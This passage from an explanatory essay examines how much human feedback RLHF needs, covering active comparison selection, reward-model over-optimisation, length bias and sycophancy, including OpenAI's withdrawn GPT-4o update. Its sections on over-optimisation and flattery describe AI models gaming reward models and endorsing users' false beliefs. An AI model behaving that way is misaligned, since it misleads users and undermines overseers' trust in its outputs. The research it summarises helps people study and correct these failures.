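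There is some evidence that using a reward model reduces the amount of feedback needed. In Asghari, Chute and colleagues' *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a Google DeepMind team tried training a model on comparisons as they came in, with and without a reward model. No version without a reward model came close to the best version with one. But a reward model also produced the verdicts in that study, so a learner with its own reward model may have had an unfair advantage.

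*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of using a reward model. Using it to pick the best of several answers to each question improved results on mathematics, science and programming tests considerably more than training the answering model on the reward model's scores did. The reward model evidently contained information that training hadn't passed on to the answering model, although picking from several answers also uses more computing for each question.

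It's less clear that judging an answer is simpler than giving one where values are concerned. A reader can find a wrong step in a proof by checking the text, but whether advice to a grieving person was good may depend on what happens to them afterwards. Judging such advice well could take as much understanding as giving it.

### More prompts without more judgements

Another result from Hou and colleagues seems to count against collecting more feedback. When they trained a model with 9 billion parameters on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward model's scores kept rising throughout, but performance on most of the reasoning tests improved quickly and then levelled off. Larger models gained less from the training. With one reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9% for one with 200 billion.

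*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered overall performance. The paper attributes the drop to a shortage of good prompts.

The 200,000 prompts in *Does RLHF Scale?* came with no new human judgements. The reward model was already trained, and the extra prompts only gave the assistant more training to score higher on it. This result therefore doesn't show that current methods gain little from much more preference data, although Asghari and colleagues cite the paper as evidence for that claim.

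The reward model itself did improve when Hou and colleagues gave it more data. They used 11,000 mathematics questions with 5 to 40 solutions each, and tested how well the model picked correct answers to other questions. Adding questions helped more than adding solutions to the same questions, and performance rose in nearly a straight line as the number of questions grew. Because the test was about correct answers in mathematics, it doesn't show how quickly a reward model learns what people value. The results do suggest that variety in the data matters more than volume, as it did when Del Pinal and colleagues spread 500 safety examples over more kinds of harm.

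Another weakness of a finished reward model is that it learned from comparisons between responses that earlier models wrote. As the assistant changes, it starts to write responses unlike any of those. One way to deal with this is to keep collecting comparisons during training.

### Four ways to collect comparisons

Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures, each starting from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, summarising and science, and set aside 1,000 more for the final evaluation.

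- The offline procedure collects every comparison on the starting model's responses, then trains a reward model, then trains the assistant.
- The periodic procedure stops after every 25,600 comparisons, trains a new reward model and assistant on everything collected so far, and uses the new assistant to write the next responses.
- The online procedure makes a small adjustment to both the reward model and the assistant after every 64 comparisons.
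- The information-directed procedure does the same, but also chooses which two responses to compare.

Updating more often helps because the comparisons then concern responses the assistant currently gives. But retraining from scratch each time takes a lot of compute, and earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues' training raises or lowers a response's probability by an amount based on the reward model's estimate of its chance of beating a rival response, minus one half. A response with a 70% chance of winning gets a push of +0.2, and its rival gets a push of −0.2. They prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every push. With a nudge of 0.01, the pushes would be +0.21 and −0.19. One plausible reason this helps is that pushing a bad response down doesn't determine what will replace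 it, whereas pushing a good one up does.

The KL penalty normally keeps the assistant close to the starting model, but here it kept the assistant close to a running average of its own recent versions. This limits how fast the assistant changes more than how far it can eventually move from the starting model. The limit of exp(1/β) on each response is therefore relative to that average, which changes during training.

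The information-directed procedure selects comparisons for which its reward model's predictions are most uncertain. To measure this uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues added 100 small networks with different random starting values to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. The assistant writes 16 responses to each prompt, giving 120 possible pairs. Each small network estimates which response in a pair would be preferred, and the procedure selects the pair for which these estimates vary most for feedback.

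This distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a close call. Suppose that half the networks give response A a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%. The average is 50%, and a verdict will show which half is wrong. If all 100 networks give it 50%, the average is the same, but another verdict would provide very little information because the choice is a toss-up. In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The procedure rated comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." as the least useful and comparing "positive" with "Neutral." as the most useful.

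With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the information-directed procedure matched what the offline procedure achieved with 200,000. The other two procedures fell in between. This more than tenfold saving is much larger than the two- to fivefold gains that Asghari and colleagues found in earlier work on choosing comparisons.

The tenfold improvement doesn't necessarily contradict Wu and colleagues, who proved that a learner can do without special exploration because the KL penalty already keeps it trying a range of responses. Their result concerns how the need for data grows, and their bound for online learning includes the factor exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1, so it leaves plenty of room for a tenfold improvement.

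### Simulated raters and the thousandfold projection

A reward model, rather than people, judged every response in this experiment. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored each response, and a random draw based on the Bradley-Terry formula determined which response was preferred. The same reward model was also used to measure how often the trained assistant beat the starting one.

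A simulated rater doesn't tire and applies the same preferences to every prompt. Its choices are partly random, but they follow exactly the formula the learner assumes. Real raters differ from one another, so the networks might use many questions on pairs that people disagree about for reasons no reward model can predict. The tenfold saving may hold with real people, but this experiment did not test that.

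Asghari and colleagues project that a million well-chosen comparisons would be worth a billion ordinary ones. They extrapolated this thousandfold gain by fitting a two-parameter curve to each procedure's results and extending both curves. The offline results stop at 200,000 comparisons, so the projection for that procedure extends to 5,000 times as many as they tested.

Small errors in the curves greatly change the estimated gain at a million comparisons. The gain grows from 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at a million only if the exponent of the information-directed procedure's loss curve is about 2.2 times that of the offline procedure's. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million would be about 230.

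Hou and colleagues found that a reward score can rise while performance on tests with right answers stays flat. The experiment by Asghari and colleagues doesn't fully address this problem either, because they measured success only by a reward model's preferences. Their example of an improved response is a school mathematics problem that the offline model got wrong and the information-directed model got right. Much of the saving in feedback could be in learning to give correct and concise answers.

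### Sending only the hard cases to people

Another way to save human effort is to let a language model judge the easy comparisons. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair in Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness and in OpenAI's dataset of Reddit post summaries. They trained a reward model on those labels, then looked for pairs where it disagreed with GPT-4o's label. Such labels are often mistakes, because they conflict with the pattern in the rest. The procedure automatically reverses the labels with the strongest disagreement, sends the next group to people, and trains a new reward model on data that repeats the human labels and leaves out the doubtful ones. It then starts again.

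| | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Share of pairs that people labelled | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy of the resulting reward model | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Accuracy after it relabelled the whole dataset to train a new one | 91.8% | 89.6% |

For the conversations, 6% is about 9,700 human labels out of 161,000. Each of these deliberately chosen labels improved accuracy 16 times as much as a randomly chosen one. Repeating the procedure without any human labels left accuracy at about 75%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, assistants trained on the final labels did slightly better than assistants trained on a full set of human labels.

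These accuracies are surprisingly high, given that OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. They are high because Xu and colleagues first cleaned the human labels. They trained a reward model on the original labels, reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions (25% for the conversations and 20% for the summaries), and treated the resulting labels as the truth. Assistants trained on the reversed labels did better, so many of the original labels were probably mistakes. But labels cleaned using one reward model are easier for another to predict, and some of the reversed labels may have been sincere minority opinions. OpenAI had also already trained GPT-4o with feedback, so 6% is the share of new human labels, not of all the human judgement involved.

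*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) combines this idea with online training. For each prompt, the assistant writes 20 responses, and each of several reward models picks the best one. If their picks are scattered, the prompt goes to an outside judge. If they mostly agree, the reward models' verdict is used instead. The assistant is trained on both kinds of verdict, but the reward models are trained only on the outside judge's, so that they don't become more confident in their own guesses by training on them.

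The table compares AERO with plain online training and with SEA, an earlier method. SEA also chooses which responses to compare and gets some of the verdicts from its reward models, but it doesn't use their disagreement to decide which prompts go to the judge. The table counts only the judge's verdicts. The scores come from AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare answers with those of a reference model and corrects for length.

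| Model | Plain online training | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12.9% with 64,000 verdicts | 14.2% with 45,300 | 15.3% with 31,500 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.8% with 64,000 | 11.5% with 45,300 | 11.7% with 27,300 |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.5% with 38,400 | 44.4% with 27,300 | 44.4% with 18,300 |

AERO did about as well as SEA or better with 30% to 40% fewer verdicts from the judge. Results were worse when Singhal and colleagues sent the same proportion of prompts to the judge but picked them at random, so choosing the right prompts accounts for at least part of the reduction. The judge was again a reward model, and this one always returned the same verdict on the same pair.

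AERO discards pairs that look like toss-ups, roughly those where the reward models estimate the chance of winning at between 29% and 71%. This could cause trouble with real people. Discarding these pairs makes sense if a close call is just noise, but on a moral question, an even split may be the most important thing to know about what people think.

### Disagreement the reward models cannot show

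All these methods look for comparisons on which existing models disagree with each other or with the existing label, so they can miss a mistake that every model makes. If every reward model in the group has learned to favour convincing answers rather than true ones, they will all rate the same convincing falsehood as the better answer. Asghari's procedure will then not request feedback on that comparison, and AERO will label the falsehood as the better answer without any human input.

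In the earlier example, a developer who knew where truthful and convincing answers differ needed only 15 expert comparisons, while one who sampled at random needed 15,000. Measuring disagreement between reward models can find those 15 comparisons automatically, but only if some of the models have already learned the right value. Random starting parameters make the models differ, but not necessarily about truth. The prompts must also include cases where the two values conflict. Asghari and colleagues chose only which responses to compare and left the choice of prompts to future work.

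### Fewer labels and simpler values

A tenfold reduction in feedback doesn't show that human values are simple, because the amount needed also depends on how the learner chooses its questions. Suppose someone accepts a white lie whenever the kindness it does exceeds some threshold between 0 and 1, and always answers reliably. A learner that asks about the midpoint of the remaining range each time finds the threshold to within a thousandth in 10 questions. A learner that asks about random cases needs around 2,000 to find the same threshold, because it could have inferred most of the answers from earlier ones.

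The large savings from better comparisons show that the older procedures wasted feedback. These savings are compatible with human values being simple, or being complicated but mostly captured by pretraining. They also lower the upper limit on how much information the feedback had to supply. Each verdict carries at most one bit, so 20,000 verdicts carry at most 2.5 kilobytes, and that was enough to teach a pretrained model what the offline procedure taught it with 200,000. This limit applies to satisfying one simulated rater on everyday prompts, and a better procedure might lower it further.

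## Whether feedback teaches the value or the raters' habits

A model needs fewer comparisons to learn which replies its raters prefer if the comparisons are well chosen. But raters' preferences reflect habits as well as values. Raters may pick a longer reply because it looks thorough, or one that agrees with the user because it feels polite, and the model can learn these habits from few comparisons too. The important cases are those where a habit and the intended value favour different replies. The selection view predicts that the model will follow the value in these cases, because it already knows the value from pretraining. The underdetermination view allows it to follow either.

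A model can end up following a habit instead of the intended value for two reasons. Its reward model may have seen too few comparisons to predict the raters well, or it may predict them well when they pick the worse reply. More comparisons from the same people reduce prediction errors but repeat the raters' own mistakes. Much of the best-known evidence covers only prediction errors.

### The gold-reward experiment

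Over-optimisation happens when training keeps raising the reward model's score after the responses have stopped getting better. Measuring it requires knowing how good the responses really are, and asking people every time is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the true quality of a response. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these labelled pairs, then optimised an assistant against the smaller models' scores. For this they used either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which means generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest score.

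The learned score kept rising as they optimised harder, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = d · (a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

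One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer had the highest learned score as the number of candidates grew.

| Candidates | Answer picked | Learned score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, described as a "structural vulnerability" | 0.95 | 0.55 |

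With 100 candidates, a worse answer, the pothole, got a higher learned score than the right one, the sponge. But the gold model also scored the pothole higher, so it counts as the better answer in the experiment. A reward model that learned this preference would count as more accurate.

Random errors in the learned score can't fully explain the fall. If the learned score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both followed a bell curve, the gold score would rise half as much as the learned score but never drop. Gao and colleagues mainly blame responses that differ from the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may usually be better in that data, so the reward model learns to prefer length, and optimisation then produces answers that are far too long.

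More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 four times hardly helped, while 8,000 different comparisons clearly did. Larger reward models ended up better but needed roughly as many comparisons to get past this threshold. This last result is some evidence against the selection view, under which a model that learned more in pretraining should need less feedback, although Gao and colleagues note that it conflicts with other results inside OpenAI.

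These results don't show how more data affects the raters' mistakes, because the gold model's verdicts were correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study.

### A thousand times the data

The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the assistant directly on comparisons. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

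Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach with each reward model rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

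Their explanation treats optimisation as picking the best of many random draws. If quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of m responses is typically about σ√(2 ln m) above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so the expected gain can't exceed

σ √(2 ln(1 + 2M)),

if any of those responses could answer any prompt. The ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by only 38%.

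The formula describes the results well, but the explanation for it is doubtful. The explanation assumes that the quality of one response is unrelated to the quality of any other, so comparing two responses teaches the learner nothing about a third. But the reward models in the experiment did generalise to the 128 test prompts, which weren't in the training data. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as the formula.

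Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with verdicts that differed from the gold model's preference about a third of the time. The pattern held, because random errors tend to cancel out. If each of 100 raters independently gets a question right two times in three, the majority will almost always be right. But if most of them prefer whichever reply is longer, the majority will be wrong whenever the shorter one is better, and adding raters won't change that.

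### Length first, content later

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects published evidence that people tend to prefer longer responses and that training on human feedback greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length. Whether more data removes or strengthens this bias depends partly on whether the bias comes from the reward model or the raters.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this at an unusually large scale in *WorldPM*. They trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange to predict which answer in each pair had more net votes. Very early in training, the model was right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy stayed about the same where the longer answer had won and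 rose steadily where the shorter one had won.

The models' predictions depended on length more than the votes did, but this excess shrank as the data and the models grew. The same happened with formatting. The models therefore learned the voters' habits first and the exceptions later. Their dependence on length never fell below the voters' own, and even a model that predicted every vote perfectly would share any unjustified preference the voters have.

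More votes also made the models better at spotting answers that look good but are wrong or off-topic. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the votes and then on 7,000 careful human comparisons scored 86.6% on one such test, while training on 800,000 comparisons without the votes gave 83.4%. This is encouraging for data efficiency, but much of what the votes taught was probably general answer quality rather than values. In a smaller trial, a model trained only on votes from the mathematics board predicted people's choices in general chat about as accurately (62.9%) as one trained on votes from the whole site (62.8%).

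On tests of which response people or an AI judge liked better, results didn't improve with more votes and sometimes got worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that their models were giving less weight to length and formatting, which the test judges still favoured. After adjusting for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, as they expected, but extra data still brought no improvement.

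The responses selected by the largest model scored best on AlpacaEval after 600,000 training pairs, but their scores on Arena Hard kept improving until 10 million. Both benchmarks use AI judges, but only Arena Hard tells its judge to value concise answers. Whether the pairs beyond the first 600,000 improved the model depends on which judge is closer to what people want.

### Agreeing with the user

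Sycophancy means endorsing a user's beliefs even when they are false. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured whether reward models share this preference. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user tentatively suggest a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score.

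The researchers then used the reward models to pick the best of N ordinary responses. Increasing N, which optimises harder for the reward model's score, made flattery more common on questions where agreement had scored higher and rarer on the others. The reward models scored truthful responses higher on most questions, so they hadn't simply learned to reward flattery.

The rule for preference fine-tuning shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing scores 0.5 higher than correcting it. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.5/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The model then agrees 29% of the time at β = 1 and 75% at β = 0.2. A model that never agreed with the false belief before fine-tuning would still never agree, so firm knowledge from pretraining offers some protection.

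More comparisons wouldn't remove this bias. Shapira and colleagues assume in their theory that the reward model has learned from unlimited data, and it still rewards flattery if the raters do. The bias depends on the average strength of the raters' preferences rather than how often they prefer agreement, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings of an agreeing response with a correcting one, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the mistake is dangerous. Agreement wins more often overall, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.1, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

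Flattery can also come from demonstrations. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a finding that fine-tuning five models on warmer conversations, without any comparisons, made them endorse users' false beliefs about 40% more. People often want warmth, as the panicking speaker did, but training on warmth alone also made the models less likely to correct people.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in trials with users, although some expert testers felt that the model's behavior wasn't quite right.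 The additional feedback made the model worse, but it was a new kind of feedback, so the case doesn't show what happens when the same raters supply more. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response, since that person may hold the mistaken belief that the response endorses. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings do come from the person who wrote the prompt, but the conjecture is untested.

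### Correcting a habit that someone has noticed

Developers can correct some habits directly. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, subtract a penalty for each token of a response to offset a preference for longer responses. Their method also allows for wrong judgments by giving each comparison its own error term, and assumes that only a few are badly wrong. This can catch errors from a careless or malicious rater, but not a habit that most raters share, because the habit would affect too many comparisons.

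A penalty for length can also go too far, because some questions need long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two ways of removing length bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer response. It also argues that correcting one bias can push optimisation towards the reward model's remaining biases.

Ties are a more precise remedy. If a long and a short reply are equally good, marking them as a tie trains the reward model to score them equally, and so not to reward length alone. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites a theoretical result that training on ties reduces reliance on irrelevant features, and proposes a way to choose the most useful ties when a developer can collect only a few. Like the expert comparisons that separate truthful answers from convincing ones, a few well-chosen ties can teach what many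 ordinary examples can't, but someone has to suspect the raters' habit before choosing ties to correct it.

Using AI-generated preference data avoids some human habits but introduces others. Many of Olmo 3's preference pairs compare a strong model's response with a weaker one's. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found that when both models were Qwen or both were Gemma, the learner could rely on the difference in length instead of quality. Pairs of Olmo 2 models didn't have this problem, but at least one such pair still gave poor results, and the paper suggests that differences in style may be the cause. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests that reward models may favour the style of model families common in their training data, whatever the quality of the response.

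### Is there a window?

Wentworth hoped for a window in which feedback is good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the model to learn the rating process, though he admitted in *Alignment By Default* that this window "may not even exist". If it does, a model trained on more and more comparisons from the same raters should first follow the value better and then worse as it learns the raters' habits.

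The size of the window depends on how hard the habits are to learn. In the earlier example, the hurried labellers' mixture of kindness and length took 100 more bits to specify than kindness alone, and the window stayed open for about 7,600 comparisons. But pretraining text contains a lot about what people approve of, what they say they value and how they vote online. If the model already has a concept close to "what a hurried rater would pick", specifying the labellers' habit might take only 5 more bits than kindness, and the window would close after about 380 comparisons. If the habit is simpler than the value, there is no window.

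The experiments on length suggest that some habits are simpler than the value. The *WorldPM* models relied on length from the start and learned the exceptions later, which is the opposite of the order Wentworth's argument requires. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. For obvious habits like this one, more data reduces the model's bias, at least until it is no larger than the raters'.

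Subtler habits could still behave as Wentworth expected. After about 12.6 million pairs, the largest *WorldPM* model's training loss dropped suddenly. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of a more general way to represent preferences, but a model that had only learned a quirk of Stack Exchange voters would show the same drop. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a separate measure of what the voters should have preferred. No published experiment seems to have increased the number of comparisons from raters with a known, subtle habit and checked the resulting models against the intended value.

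More data could also do harm by encouraging developers to optimise harder. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the assistant move further from its starting point as the number of comparisons grows, because a more accurate reward model can withstand more optimisation. That is good advice if the remaining errors are random. But if the raters slightly prefer flattery, the extra optimisation amplifies that preference, which the extra comparisons don't remove. For example, lowering β, which allows more optimisation, raised agreement with a false belief from 29% to 75%.
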